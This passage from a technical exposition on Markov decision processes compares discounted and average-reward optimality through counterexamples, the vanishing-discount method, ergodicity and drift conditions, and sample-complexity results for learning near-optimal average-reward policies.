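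Ross's 1967 technical report *Non-Discounted Denumerable Markovian Decision Models* gives almost the same example in terms of costs. Staying in state $i$ for a step has cost $1/i$, and moving on has cost 1. If the reward is 1 minus the cost, the rewards are the same as above, but an agent that stays can still move on later. This makes a gain of 1 possible, because an agent that stays in each state $i$ for about $i$ steps before moving on loses only about 2 per state, while its visits get longer. But no deterministic stationary policy achieves this gain, and the discount-optimal policies still converge to the policy that always moves on.

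### Different limits for the same process

In another of Ross's examples, the discount-optimal policies themselves have a poor gain. Stated in rewards, the agent earns 1 per step while it waits. After waiting $n$ steps it can cash in, which pays 2 per step for the next $n$ steps and nothing after that. Cashing in after $n$ steps has a scaled discounted value of

$$1 + \gamma^n - 2\gamma^{2n},$$

which is highest, at 1.125, when $\gamma^n = \tfrac14$. At γ = 0.99 this means waiting 138 steps. Since waiting forever is worth only 1, an agent that maximizes discounted value always cashes in eventually, and its gain is 0. Waiting forever has a gain of 1.

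With a known deadline, the agent can do better still by waiting for half the time and cashing in for the other half, for an average of 1.5. The best finite-horizon average tends to 1.5, the best scaled discounted value tends to 1.125, and the best gain of any one policy is 1. For each fixed policy, the finite-horizon average and the scaled discounted value converge to the same gain. The limits of the best values differ because the best $n$ grows with the horizon.

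Shvartsman shows that this can happen even if the state space is closed and bounded and the costs are continuous. In simplified form, a point starts at position 0 and moves at a constant speed that the decision-maker chooses at the start. Each step has a cost of 1, except between positions 1 and 2, where the cost is 0. With a horizon of $T$ steps, the best speed is $2/T$, which keeps the point between positions 1 and 2 for the second half of the run and gives an average cost of ½. With discounting, a point that takes $m$ steps to reach position 1 has a scaled cost of $1-\gamma^m+\gamma^{2m}$, and the lowest possible value is ¾. Every fixed speed has a long-run average cost of 1.

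Shvartsman also notes that the two limits always agree in problems of this kind if the decision-maker can choose the starting state. Here the point could start at rest in the free zone and never incur a penalty.

With infinitely many states, the limit can fail to exist even for a single stationary policy, because the state can record the time. Bishop and colleagues give an example with states 0, 1, 2, … and a single action, which leads from state $n$ to state $n+1$ and gives reward $u_n$. The rewards can form any bounded sequence, including the factorial blocks from earlier, for which neither the running average nor the scaled discounted value converges.

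Another of their sequences has 0s from step $k!$ up to step $2k!$, for every $k$, and 1s elsewhere. Its running average repeatedly falls to about ½, but the lower limit of its scaled discounted value is ¾. We can use it to illustrate a result from *Averaging vs. Discounting in Dynamic Programming* (Flynn, 1974), that a Blackwell-optimal policy need not have the best average if there are infinitely many states. Suppose the agent chooses at the start between this sequence and a constant reward of 0.6. Choosing the sequence is Blackwell optimal because it has the higher discounted value for every γ close enough to 1. But the constant reward is better if we score each policy by the lower limit of its running average, which is 0.6 for the constant reward and 0.5 for the sequence. *Conditions for the Equivalence of Optimality Criteria in Dynamic Programming* (Flynn, 1976) gives fairly weak conditions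 that rule such cases out.

### The vanishing-discount method

To prove that a process avoids these problems, the usual approach is the vanishing-discount method, which Howard Taylor used in 1965 for replacement problems and Ross extended. Suppose that the process has countably many states, finitely many actions in each state, and bounded rewards. The method works as follows:

1. Choose a reference state $z$ and define the relative values $h_\gamma(s) = V^*_\gamma(s) - V^*_\gamma(z)$.
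2. Subtract $\gamma V^*_\gamma(z)$ from both sides of the discounted optimality equation. This gives
$$(1-\gamma)V^*_\gamma(z) + h_\gamma(s) = \max_a\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,h_\gamma(s')\Big].$$
3. Assume that some constant $N$ satisfies $|h_\gamma(s)| \le N$ for every state and for every γ in some sequence that tends to 1.
4. Choose a subsequence along which $(1-\gamma)V^*_\gamma(z)$ converges to a number $g$ and $h_\gamma(s)$ converges to some $h(s)$ in every state. To do this, take a subsequence that works for the first state, then a subsequence of it that also works for the second, and so on. Finally, take the first term of the first subsequence, the second term of the second, and so on down the list.
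5. Let γ tend to 1 along this subsequence, which gives
$$g + h(s) = \max_a\Big[r(s,a) + \sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,h(s')\Big].$$

This is the average-reward optimality equation. The limit $g$ doesn't depend on the state because $(1-\gamma)V^*_\gamma(s)$ and $(1-\gamma)V^*_\gamma(z)$ differ by $(1-\gamma)h_\gamma(s)$, which is at most $(1-\gamma)N$ in size.

Step 4 needs only a separate bound on each state's relative value, but this isn't enough for step 5 because an action may lead to infinitely many states. Without a common bound, states with tiny probabilities and huge relative values could contribute to the sum for every γ below 1 and yet be missing from the limit.

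It remains to show that $g$ is the highest gain. Under any policy, the equation limits the expected reward at each step to $g$ plus the current $h$ minus the expected next $h$. Adding this up over $n$ steps gives

$$\frac1n\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r(S_t,A_t)\right] \le g + \frac{h(S_0) - \mathbb{E}[h(S_n)]}{n},$$

with equality for a policy that always takes a maximizing action. Since $h$ never exceeds $N$ in size, the last term tends to zero. So no policy, however complicated, has a gain above $g$, and the maximizing policy attains it. Ross proves that any limit of the discount-optimal policies along the sequence is such a policy.

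In Ross's version of the waiting example, the argument works until this last step. For a fixed state $i$, the relative value $V^*_\gamma(i) - V^*_\gamma(1)$ tends to $i-1$ as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The optimality equation holds with $g = 1$ and $h(i) = i-1$. Its left side is $i$. On the right side, moving on gives $i$ and staying gives $i - 1/i$, so moving on is the maximizing action in every state. But moving on $n$ times raises $h$ by $n$, so the last term in the formula is $-1$ instead of zero, and the average reward of always moving on is $1 - 1 = 0$.

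A lower bound on the relative values is enough for a weaker result, that the gains of discount-optimal policies approach the best possible gain as $\gamma \to 1$. The gain of a policy that is discount-optimal at $\gamma$ is the long-run average of $(1-\gamma)V^*_\gamma(S_t)$, by the same calculation that gave $\mu\cdot V_\gamma = g/(1-\gamma)$. If $V^*_\gamma(s) \ge V^*_\gamma(z) - N$ for every state $s$, with $N$ independent of $\gamma$, then the gain is at least $(1-\gamma)(V^*_\gamma(z) - N)$, so it approaches the best possible gain from $z$. In Ross's waiting example, no state has a lower value than state 1, which is why the gains in the table approach 1 even though the limiting policy is so bad. In the cashing-in example, the value is about $1.125/(1-\gamma)$ at the start and 0 once the agent has used up its payments. The difference grows without bound as $\gamma \to 1$, so the lower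 bound fails, and the discount-optimal policies have a gain of 0.

### From replacement problems to the Doeblin condition

The assumption in step 3 is about the optimal discounted values, which we usually don't know in advance. Much of the later work is therefore on conditions on the transition probabilities that guarantee a bound.

Taylor's replacement problems have an action that returns the process to a fixed state, as when a firm replaces a worn machine with a new one. By Ross's account, Taylor proved that an optimal stationary policy exists if we can restrict attention to policies whose expected time between replacements has a common bound. Cyrus Derman dealt with general countable-state processes in 1966 without using discounting. He assumed that the optimality equation has a bounded solution, but Ross points out that we can't check this assumption directly. Derman and Veinott then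 found a condition on the chains themselves. Under every deterministic stationary policy, the process must return to each state in a finite expected time, and the expected time to reach some fixed state must have one bound for all policies and starting states.

Ross needs this bound only for the discount-optimal policies, along a sequence of discount factors that tends to 1. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and $M$, and the discount-optimal policy takes at most $N$ steps on average to get from any state to $z$. It collects at most $MN$ on average along the way. The delay in reaching $z$ lowers the value from $z$ onward by at most $(1-\gamma)N\,V^*_\gamma(z)$, which is also at most $MN$ because $V^*_\gamma(z)$ is at most $M/(1-\gamma)$. The relative values are therefore at most $MN$ in absolute value.

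In the simplest case, every action leads to one particular state with probability at least $\alpha$, so $N = 1/\alpha$. Ross treats each step as a coin toss that lands heads with probability $\alpha$, where heads sends the process to that state and starts a new cycle. Each cycle therefore continues after each step with probability $1-\alpha$, which acts as a discount factor. This reduces the problem exactly to a discounted one, and Iwamoto later extended the reduction to general state spaces.

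The Doeblin condition requires a return to a finite set instead of a single state. There must be a finite set $K$, a number of steps $\ell$ and a probability $c > 0$ such that, from every starting state, the chain is in $K$ after $\ell$ steps with probability at least $c$. Kadota (1979) credits this form to Hordijk in *Countable State Markovian Decision Processes under the Doeblin Conditions*. The chain then has finitely many recurrent classes, and within each class the effect of the starting state fades at a geometric rate, apart from periodic alternation.

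In Kadota's setting, the chain may still have several recurrent classes, so the gains can depend on the starting state and the relative values may be unbounded. Kadota instead compares each policy's discounted value with that policy's gain. He assumes that every stationary policy satisfies the Doeblin condition and that the sums of $P^t - P^*$ over the first $n$ steps are bounded uniformly in $n$ and the policy. One constant then bounds the difference between $V^\pi_\gamma$ and $g^\pi/(1-\gamma)$ for every stationary policy $\pi$.

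Kadota uses this to recover much of the theory for finitely many states. Some limit of discount-optimal policies is nearly optimal in Blackwell's sense, Howard's improvement step never lowers the gain, and the totals from value iteration, divided by the number of steps, converge to the optimal gain.

Iwamoto uses a stronger form of the condition to make the gain constant on general state spaces. For each stationary policy, there must be a set of positive measure and a fixed number of steps after which the chain's probability density is at least some $\delta > 0$ throughout the set, whatever the starting state. This rules out two separate recurrent classes, so the chain has a single stationary distribution.

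### Drift conditions and a queue

An unlimited queue doesn't satisfy the Doeblin condition if the server finishes at most one customer per step. For any $\ell$ and any finite set $K$, some queues are too long to reach $K$ within $\ell$ steps. But a long queue tends to get shorter if customers arrive more slowly than the server can handle them, and a drift condition expresses this tendency.

Suppose that at each step a queue grows by one customer with probability 0.3, shrinks by one with probability 0.5, and otherwise stays the same. (An empty queue can only grow or stay empty.) A queue of $i$ customers loses 0.2 customers per step on average. The function $y(i) = 5i$ therefore falls by 1 per step on average until the queue is empty, which means that emptying it takes $5i$ steps on average. In general, a drift condition requires a nonnegative function $y$ with

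$$y(s) \ge 1 + \sum_{s'\neq 0}p(s'|s,a)\,y(s')$$

for every state $s$ and action $a$. The expected time to reach state 0 is then at most $y(s)$ under every policy.

To bound costs instead of time, we replace the 1 with the cost per step. If each customer costs 1 per step, we need a function that falls by $i$ per step on average when there are $i$ customers, and $2.5i^2 + 10i$ does. With ten customers, the queue takes an average of 50 steps to empty and costs an average of 350. The long-run average cost is 1.5 per step, so starting with ten customers instead of none costs an extra $350 - 50\times1.5 = 275$. With $i$ customers, the extra cost is $2.5i(i+1)$. No constant bounds this extra cost for all $i$, so the method in its original form doesn't apply.

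Hordijk (1975), in *Regenerative Markov decision models*, lets the bound grow with the state. He starts with a function $y_0$ that is at least 1 and at least as large as any reward or cost in each state. Then $y_1$ bounds the expected total of $y_0$ until the process reaches state 0, and $y_2$ bounds the expected total of $y_1$ in the same way. The relative values are then at most a constant times $y_1$ in absolute value. The expected value of $y_1$ at the next state is finite and changes continuously with the decision, so step 5 still works. The function $y_2$ ensures that $\mathbb{E}[y_1(S_n)]/n$ tends to zero, so the last term in the formula for the average reward also vanishes.

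Hordijk verifies the condition for a shop with a limit on unfilled orders and for a queue in which the manager sets the price of service. In the queue, even at the lowest price, customers must arrive more slowly than the server can serve them. The rewards may grow as fast as any polynomial in the queue length.

The condition has to hold for every policy, which excludes a model where the manager can close the service desk and let the queue grow forever. For such a model, Hordijk suggests allowing only policies that keep the desk open when more than some large number of customers are waiting. This restriction is harmless if the excluded policies are clearly bad, but in other models we would have to prove separately that it is harmless.

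### Unbounded costs and general state spaces

Sennott treats the costs of queues like this one as negative rewards, so rewards have an upper bound but no lower one. Her 1989 conditions restrict the discounted values directly, so they don't require every policy to be stable. In terms of rewards, one constant must bound all relative values from above, while the lower bound $-M(s)$ may depend on the state. The expected value of $M$ one step later must also be finite for at least one action in each state. A queue easily meets these bounds under a sensible policy, because starting with more customers is never better than starting with none and is worse by at most a finite amount.

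With only a constant upper bound, step 5 gives an inequality:

$$g + h(s) \le \max_a\Big[r(s,a) + \sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,h(s')\Big].$$

Very negative relative values in unlikely states can lower the sum for every γ but disappear in the limit, which makes the right side too large. The inequality is still enough to find an optimal policy. Summing the inequality over $n$ steps under the policy that attains the maximum shows that the average reward is at least $g + (h(S_0) - \mathbb{E}[h(S_n)])/n$. Because $h$ is bounded above, the last term can't stay below zero in the limit, so the gain is at least $g$. No policy can do better, because the lower limit of any policy's average reward is at most the lower limit of its scaled discounted value, which is at most $g$.

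The waiting example violates the upper bound, since the relative value of state $i$ tends to $i-1$.

If the states form a continuum, such as all possible water levels in a reservoir, we can't choose subsequences one state at a time. There may also be no best action, or no way to choose best actions that gives a measurable policy. Manfred Schäl's 1993 conditions deal with these problems by adding continuity and compactness assumptions. They also require that, for each state, the gap between its discounted value and the highest value of any state stay bounded as γ approaches 1. Together, these conditions again guarantee an optimality inequality and an optimal stationary policy.

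Onésimo Hernández-Lerma and Jean Lasserre's 1996 textbook uses a similar framework. According to *Measurized Markov Decision Processes* (Adelman and Olivares-Nadal, 2024), the reward must be upper semicontinuous, which means that it can't jump down at a single point. For any given amount, the state-action pairs with at least that much reward must form a compact set. The expected value of any bounded function of the next state must also vary continuously with the state and action. Adelman and Olivares-Nadal consider these assumptions easy to check and broad enough for most practical control problems.

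Bäuerle (2021), in *Mean Field Markov Decision Processes*, applies the method to large populations. The state is the distribution of individuals over locations, such as drivers on a road network, and the aim is to maximize their average reward. Under ergodicity assumptions, Bäuerle derives an optimality inequality and an optimal policy for an infinitely large population. That policy is nearly optimal for the discounted problem when the population is large and γ is close to 1, which is useful because the average-reward problem can be easier to solve. If rewards depend only on where people are, we can first find the best distribution and then choose random moves that lead the population to it.

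### Limits that vary with the state

All these methods except Kadota's give a constant gain. When the limit may depend on the starting state, long finite horizons and weak discounting can lead to different optimal values, even if both limits exist. Renault notes that Ehud Lehrer and Sylvain Sorin found an example of this. As Sorin, Vigeral and Venel describe it, the best plan for $2n$ steps earns 0 in each of the first $n$ steps and 1 in each of the rest, much like cashing in.

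Lehrer and Sorin also proved, in *A uniform tauberian theorem in dynamic programming* (1992), that if rewards are bounded, the best $n$-step averages converge uniformly over all states if and only if the best scaled discounted values do, and the two limits are then equal. Convergence isn't uniform in the cashing-in example because, for any $n$, there is a state in which the agent has just cashed in and will receive 2 for the next $n$ steps. The $n$-step average from that state is 2, but the long-run average is 0.

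The theorem covers only deterministic problems, but this restriction is mild. Adelman and Olivares-Nadal show that we can rewrite a random process as a deterministic one whose states are probability distributions.

Uniform convergence guarantees less than the vanishing-discount method does. In Ross's waiting example, both kinds of optimal value converge uniformly to 1, but the limit of the discount-optimal policies has a gain of 0. Sorin and colleagues cite a result by Dov Monderer and Sorin that uniform convergence also doesn't guarantee a "uniform value", which requires, for any tolerance, a single plan that is nearly optimal for every sufficiently long horizon. Renault's *Uniform value in dynamic programming* (2008) proves that such plans exist if rewards are uniformly continuous, finitely many balls of any given radius can cover the state space, and the dynamics never force nearby states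 apart. Shvartsman's moving point violates the last condition, because two points with slightly different speeds move further and further apart.

Cannarsa, Gaubert and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of the vanishing discount limit for optimal control problems*, describe what the limit must be when it isn't constant. Suppose the state space is compact. In terms of rewards, they consider pairs of continuous functions η and $u$ that satisfy

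$$\eta(s) \ge \mathbb{E}[\eta(S')\mid s,a], \qquad \eta(s) + u(s) \ge r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[u(S')\mid s,a]$$

for every state and action, where $S'$ is the next state. Each such η is an upper bound on the long-run average. By the first inequality, η can't rise on average under any policy. Adding up the second over $n$ steps then shows that the average reward from $s$ is at most $\eta(s)$ plus a term that shrinks like $1/n$, because $u$ is bounded.

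By the theorem, if the best scaled discounted values converge uniformly, even if only along a sequence of discount factors, their limit is the infimum of all these bounds, so different sequences can't have different uniform limits. For the robot that earns 3 per step on the plateau and 1 in the valley, the smallest η is 3 on the plateau and 1 in the valley. If we swap the rewards, the first inequality requires η on the plateau to be at least as high as in the valley, so the smallest η is 3 in both places. With finitely many states and actions, we can find the smallest η by solving a linear program that Eric Denardo and Bennett Fox introduced.

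The theorem doesn't prove that a uniform limit exists. Avrachenkov and colleagues don't assume that one does, and use the optimal values of an infinite-dimensional linear program and its dual to bound both the finite-horizon and the discounted limits from above and below. If the two optimal values are equal, both limits exist and agree. In Shvartsman's example the two limits differ, so the optimal values must differ too, which can't happen with feasible linear programs of finite size.

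Even where the limit exists, convergence can be slower than in a finite process. Cannarsa and colleagues give an example that we can interpret as a process with two states and infinitely many actions. In the first state, the agent chooses a probability $p$ of staying rather than moving to the second, and receives $-p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which is largest when the outcome is most uncertain. Once in the second state, it stays there forever and earns nothing. The best total over $n$ steps from the first state is $\ln(n+1)$. The optimal gain is therefore 0, but the total grows without bound, so no finite bias can describe the advantage of starting in the first state.

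## Learning an average-reward policy with a discount factor close to one

So far we have assumed that the transition probabilities are known. A program that has to estimate them from samples can't compute the Blackwell threshold, which depends on how finely the probabilities and rewards vary. But it can aim for a policy whose gain is within a tolerance ε of the best, and a much lower discount factor is often enough.

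Most of the theory assumes a generative model, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action we choose. We know the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, but not the transition probabilities. The simplest method, called the plug-in approach, draws $n$ next states for each state and action, treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, and solves the resulting process.

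### A discount factor for a given accuracy

Suppose the process is weakly communicating, so that the optimal gain $g^*$ is the same from every state, and let $h^*$ be the optimal bias. The right side of the average-reward optimality equation is a maximum over actions, so every policy π satisfies $r_\pi \le g^* + h^* - P_\pi h^*$. Taking the discounted sum of both sides gives

$$V^\pi_\gamma \;\le\; \frac{g^*}{1-\gamma} + h^* - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P_\pi^{t+1}h^*.$$

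The last term is a weighted average of the entries of $h^*$. The difference between $h^*(s)$ and such an average can't exceed the span, $\mathrm{sp}(h^*)$, which is the largest entry minus the smallest. A policy that attains the maximum in every state turns the inequality into an equality, so its value is also at least $g^*/(1-\gamma) - \mathrm{sp}(h^*)$. Multiplying by $1-\gamma$, we get

$$\big|(1-\gamma)V^*_\gamma(s) - g^*\big| \;\le\; (1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{sp}(h^*) \quad\text{for every state } s.$$

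*Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Infinite-horizon Average-reward Markov Decision Processes* (Wei, Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues, 2019) proves this bound for every γ. For the two-state machine with a fixed policy, the span is 10, so the bound at γ = 0.99 is 0.1. The actual error is 0.074 when the machine starts in the shop and 0.025 when it starts in the running state.

A bound on the values also gives a guarantee about policies. Suppose a policy's discounted value is within κ of the best in every state. By the formula $P^*V_\gamma = g/(1-\gamma)$, its gain is an average of its scaled discounted values, so

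$$g^\pi \;\ge\; g^* - (1-\gamma)\big(\mathrm{sp}(h^*) + \kappa\big).$$

Let $H$ now denote one plus the span of the optimal bias, rather than the deviation matrix. With $1/(1-\gamma) = H/\varepsilon$, an exact solution of the discounted problem loses at most $\varepsilon$ in gain, and a solution with a discounted error of $H$ loses at most $2\varepsilon$. *Near Sample-Optimal Reduction-based Policy Learning for Average Reward MDP* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2022) proves a guarantee of the same form with larger constants.

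In the investment example, finding a near-optimal policy takes a much shorter horizon than finding an exactly optimal one. If paying 1 now earns 0.001 at every later step, the Blackwell threshold corresponds to a horizon of 1,001 steps. With a tolerance of 0.01, the rule requires only about 200. At that horizon, the discount-optimal policy never invests, which lowers its gain by only 0.001.

### The price in samples

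The number of samples depends on how much the discounted reward varies from run to run. Up to constants and logarithms, getting within κ of the best discounted value takes about

$$n \approx \frac{v}{(1-\gamma)\,\kappa^2}$$

samples for each state and action, where $v$ is the largest variance of the discounted reward on a single run. The discounted reward lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so $v$ is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the total is therefore of order $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\kappa^2)$. This is the best possible rate for discounted problems in general.

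For the average-reward problem, we need $1/(1-\gamma)$ of order $H/\varepsilon$ and can allow κ to be of order $H$. Substituting these gives

$$\frac{SA\,(H/\varepsilon)^3}{H^2} = \frac{SAH}{\varepsilon^3},$$

which is the rate that Wang and colleagues obtained. An error of $H$ is large for a discounted problem, and they relied on a 2020 algorithm by Gen Li and others that was the first with a guarantee at the optimal rate for errors of any size.

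Earlier work by Yujia Jin and Aaron Sidford used the same reduction with a mixing time in place of the span $H$, which depends only on optimal behavior. The mixing time measures how long the state distribution takes to stop depending on the starting state under the slowest policy, so a single slow policy can make it huge, and a periodic one makes it infinite.

Wang and colleagues also proved that any method needs at least about $SAH/\varepsilon^2$ samples in the worst case, which is smaller than the upper bound by a factor of $1/\varepsilon$. For 100 states, 10 actions, $H = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the upper bound is 10 billion samples and the lower bound is 100 million.

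### Closing the gap

Zurek and Chen (2024), in *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs*, closed the gap, up to logarithms, with a better estimate of the variance $v$. They divide a run into blocks of $H$ steps. The reward within a block can vary by at most $H$. The value at the end of the block is close to $g^*/(1-\gamma)$ plus the bias of the state reached. The large term is the same in every state, so this value also varies only by an amount of order $H$. Each block therefore contributes a variance of order $H^2$. About $1/((1-\gamma)H)$ blocks fit into the horizon, so

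$$v \;\approx\; H^2\cdot\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)H} = \frac{H}{1-\gamma},$$

which is far below $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ when the horizon is much longer than $H$. The discounted rate becomes $SAH/((1-\gamma)^2\kappa^2)$, and substituting the same γ and κ as before gives $SAH/\varepsilon^2$.

This argument needs one more step, because the program follows the policy that looks best in the estimated process, and that policy's values might have a much larger span than those of the truly optimal policy. Zurek and Chen bound that span by a constant times $H$ plus the error in evaluating the policy, and then use this inequality to bound the error. *Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2023) independently reached the corresponding rate, but under the assumption that every policy mixes quickly.

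The improved rate is consistent with the general lower bound for discounted problems, which contains $1/(1-\gamma)^3$, because that bound uses processes built for a particular $\gamma$, whose transient states take about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps to leave. Here the process is fixed before we choose $\gamma$ to suit it, so lengthening the horizon doesn't make the process itself any harder.

Logarithmic factors remained until 2026, when Zurek and Chen removed the unnecessary ones in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*. Let δ be the probability of failure that we accept. They prove that discounted planning on the estimated process needs on the order of

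$$\frac{SAH}{\varepsilon^2}\log\frac{SA}{\delta}$$

samples, and that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The earlier rates also contained the logarithm of $1/\varepsilon$, which came from the long horizon.

That logarithm came from how earlier proofs bounded the change in the expected next value caused by errors in the estimated probabilities for a state $s$ and an action. Standard inequalities bound this change if the value function doesn't depend on the samples used to estimate the probabilities, but here it does. Earlier proofs therefore fixed the value of $s$ at some number $u$, which makes the other values independent of the samples from $s$. The right $u$ is unknown, so the proofs covered a grid of candidates that grew with the horizon or the number of samples. Zurek and Chen show that the error in the Bellman equation at $s$ increases with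 $u$, so they need to check only two candidates, one on each side of the right value.

The result applies to nonadaptive sampling, where we decide how often to try each action in each state before seeing any outcomes. It determines how the number of samples grows, but not how many we need in practice. With the constants in the theorem, the example with 100 states and 10 actions would take about 770 billion samples for each state-action pair at δ = 0.05. Zurek and Chen did not try to optimize these constants.

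### When the span is unknown

Setting γ this way requires an upper bound on $H$, which we may not be able to get from samples. In the leaking chain from earlier, the bias has a span of 1 divided by the leak probability. If no leak appears in a thousand samples, we can't tell whether the span is a million or a billion. Zurek and Chen prove that, for any number of samples, some process with a span of 1 is practically indistinguishable from another with an arbitrarily large span.

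One solution is to use the diameter $D$ instead, which is the expected time to get from one state to another by the fastest policy, for the worst pair of states. With rewards between 0 and 1, the span is at most $D$, since starting in a bad state loses at most one unit of reward per step until a good one is reached. The machine takes an average of 10 steps to break down and 3⅓ steps to return to service, so its diameter is 10. If we divide its rewards by 4 to put them on the same scale, its span is 2.5.

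*Bellman Residual Bracketing* shows that we can get a rate of $SAD\log(SA/\delta)/\varepsilon^2$ without discounting and without knowing $D$. The method solves the average-reward problem on the estimated process and, among the policies with the highest gain, chooses one with the largest bias. This rate is optimal up to a constant for processes with a given diameter, but it can be much worse than the rate based on $H$, because two states may be far apart yet almost equally good.

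We can't estimate the span reliably, but a program can learn almost as fast without knowing it. Zurek and Chen showed in 2025 that trying about $\log n$ discount factors and using a statistical test to choose among the resulting policies achieves the span-based rate up to logarithmic factors. Combining this procedure with the 2026 analysis would add a term of about $\log\log n$ to the factor $\log(SA/\delta)$, and they don't know whether that term is avoidable.

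### Learning from a single run

A simulator can restart from any state, but an agent that learns while it acts has to continue from wherever it is. The usual measure of its performance is regret, the total reward it loses over $T$ steps compared with earning $g^*$ at every step.

Wei and colleagues also use discounting for this problem. Their algorithm is a version of Q-learning, which stores an estimated discounted value for each action in each state. After each step, it moves the estimate toward the observed reward plus γ times the highest estimate at the next state. It also adds a bonus for rarely tried actions so that the agent explores them.

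Let $N = 1/(1-\gamma)$ be the horizon. By the span bound, discounting adds at most $\mathrm{sp}(h^*)/N$ to the regret per step, or $T\,\mathrm{sp}(h^*)/N$ over $T$ steps. A longer horizon reduces this term but makes the values harder to learn, which adds regret of order $\sqrt{NT}$. The two terms balance when $N$ is about $T^{1/3}$, which gives a regret of order $T^{2/3}$.

The best possible order of regret is $\sqrt{T}$, and algorithms that estimate the transition probabilities explicitly can reach it. Over a million steps, $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000, while the $T^{2/3}$ of Wei and colleagues' algorithm is 10,000, before constants and factors for the size of the problem. Even so, theirs was the first algorithm without an explicit model whose regret grows more slowly than $T$ in every weakly communicating process.

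### Decisions that the agent can't undo

If the process isn't weakly communicating, we can no longer tell from the span how long a horizon we need. Zurek and Chen give an example with three states. From the start, a safe action leads to a state with reward 0.5 forever. A tempting action gives reward 1 and usually stays at the start, but with probability $1/T$ it leads to a state with reward 0 forever. The safe action is best in the long run, and the optimal policy's bias is zero in every state.

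Repeating the tempting action has a discounted value of $1/(1-\gamma+\gamma/T)$, which exceeds $0.5/(1-\gamma)$ when the horizon is shorter than $T+1$ steps. Suppose $T = 1{,}000$ and ε = 0.01. Since $H = 1$, the rule for weakly communicating processes suggests a horizon of 100 steps. An agent with that horizon picks the tempting action and gets a gain of 0 instead of 0.5. It also needs about 1,000 samples of the tempting action to see the bad outcome once.

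Zurek and Chen therefore add a second quantity, $B$, which bounds the expected time that any deterministic policy spends in transient states. In the example, $B = T$. They prove that a horizon of order $(B+H)/\varepsilon$ is enough, and that the number of samples is of order

$$\frac{SA\,(B+H)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

up to logarithms, with a matching lower bound. These results require a simulator. An agent on a single run may enter a bad recurrent class before it has learned to avoid it, and no algorithm can then guarantee low regret.

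The 2026 method by Yu and Heidt finds the optimal gain without discounting. It requires knowledge of which moves are possible, but not their probabilities. It learns the best gain within each subsystem of Bather's decomposition and, at the same time, which subsystem to settle in. Yu and Heidt prove that the estimates converge to the optimal gain with probability 1, and that after a finite time the method produces only policies with the highest gain. Unlike Zurek and Chen's guarantee, theirs doesn't specify how many samples are needed. The data may have to come from several runs, because a single run can get stuck in one part of the process.

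### Allowing for a wrong model

A simulator may differ from the system the policy will control. Robust methods allow for this by choosing the policy with the best worst case over a set of possible transition probabilities. The worst-case scaled discounted value then has to converge to the worst-case gain, which doesn't follow from convergence under each fixed choice of probabilities.

Suppose a state gives a reward of 0 and, at each step, moves with probability p to an absorbing state that gives a reward of 1, and otherwise stays put. If p can be any positive number up to 0.1, the gain is 1 for every p. But at any fixed γ below 1, a small enough p brings the scaled discounted value arbitrarily close to 0, so the worst case over p stays at 0 as γ approaches 1. Wang, Velasquez and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, rule this out by assuming that the set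 of transition probabilities is closed and that every policy has a single recurrent class for every member of the set. They prove that convergence is then uniform over the set, so the worst-case scaled discounted value converges to the worst-case gain.

Two papers from 2026 measure how many samples are needed. In *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, Yang, Chen and Chi (2026) assume a single recurrent class throughout and let the true transition probabilities differ from the simulator's. For each state and action, up to σ of the probability can move from some next states to others. Moving that much probability changes the expected bias at the next state by at most σ times the span of the bias, so the optimal gain falls by at most that amount. For the machine with σ = 0.01, this bound is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. The worst case raises the breakdown probability to 0.11 and lowers the repair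 probability to 0.29, and the gain falls by the full 0.1, from 3 to 2.9.

Let $H_0$ be the span for the simulator's process and $H_\sigma$ the span for the robust problem. If ε is larger than about $\sigma H_0$, the number of samples is of order $SA\min\{H_0,H_\sigma\}/\varepsilon^2$. If ε is smaller, it is of order

$$\frac{SA}{\varepsilon^2}\Big(\min\{H_0,H_\sigma\} + \sigma H_\sigma^2\Big).$$

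Yang and colleagues prove that these rates are optimal up to logarithmic factors, and achieve them by solving discounted problems, even when both spans are unknown. The extra term for robustness is small when the tolerance is loose, but can grow with the square of the span when the tolerance is strict.

Lu, Chen and Si (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, drop the assumption of a single recurrent class and cover several ways of measuring how far the true probabilities may be from the simulator's. Their discounted method doesn't require knowing the span either. Up to logarithms, it uses on the order of $SA\,\mathrm{sp}^2/(p^2\varepsilon^2)$ samples, where sp is the span of the robust bias and $p$ is the smallest positive transition probability in the simulator. Rare transitions can make this number very large. For the kind of uncertainty that Yang and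 colleagues consider, their rate avoids the factor $1/p^2$.

### A large number that every value shares

The results for plug-in methods assume that we can solve the estimated discounted problem accurately. Programs that learn values step by step must also learn the offset $g/(1-\gamma)$ that all the values share. For the machine at γ = 0.999, this offset is 3,000, while its two values differ by only about 10.

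Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, estimates the values of a fixed policy. After earning $R_t$ in state $S_t$ and moving to $S_{t+1}$, the program makes the update

$$V(S_t) \leftarrow V(S_t) + \alpha\big[R_t + \gamma V(S_{t+1}) - V(S_t)\big],$$

where α is a step size. The bracket is the TD error, the difference between the new evidence and the old estimate.

Suppose we start the machine's estimates at zero, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.999, and in each round update both states at once with the expected TD errors. The error in the average value shrinks by a factor of $1-\alpha(1-\gamma) = 0.9999$ each round, so it takes about 6,900 rounds to halve. The error in the difference between the states' values shrinks by a factor of about 0.96 and halves in 17 rounds.

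With such regular updates, the better state would have the higher estimate long before the estimates reached the right level. Real programs usually update one state at a time from random samples. If the agent happens to visit one state often at first, that state's estimate rises toward 3,000 sooner than the others, and the state looks better regardless of its rewards. Schneckenreither warns that an agent may then go back and forth between a few familiar states.

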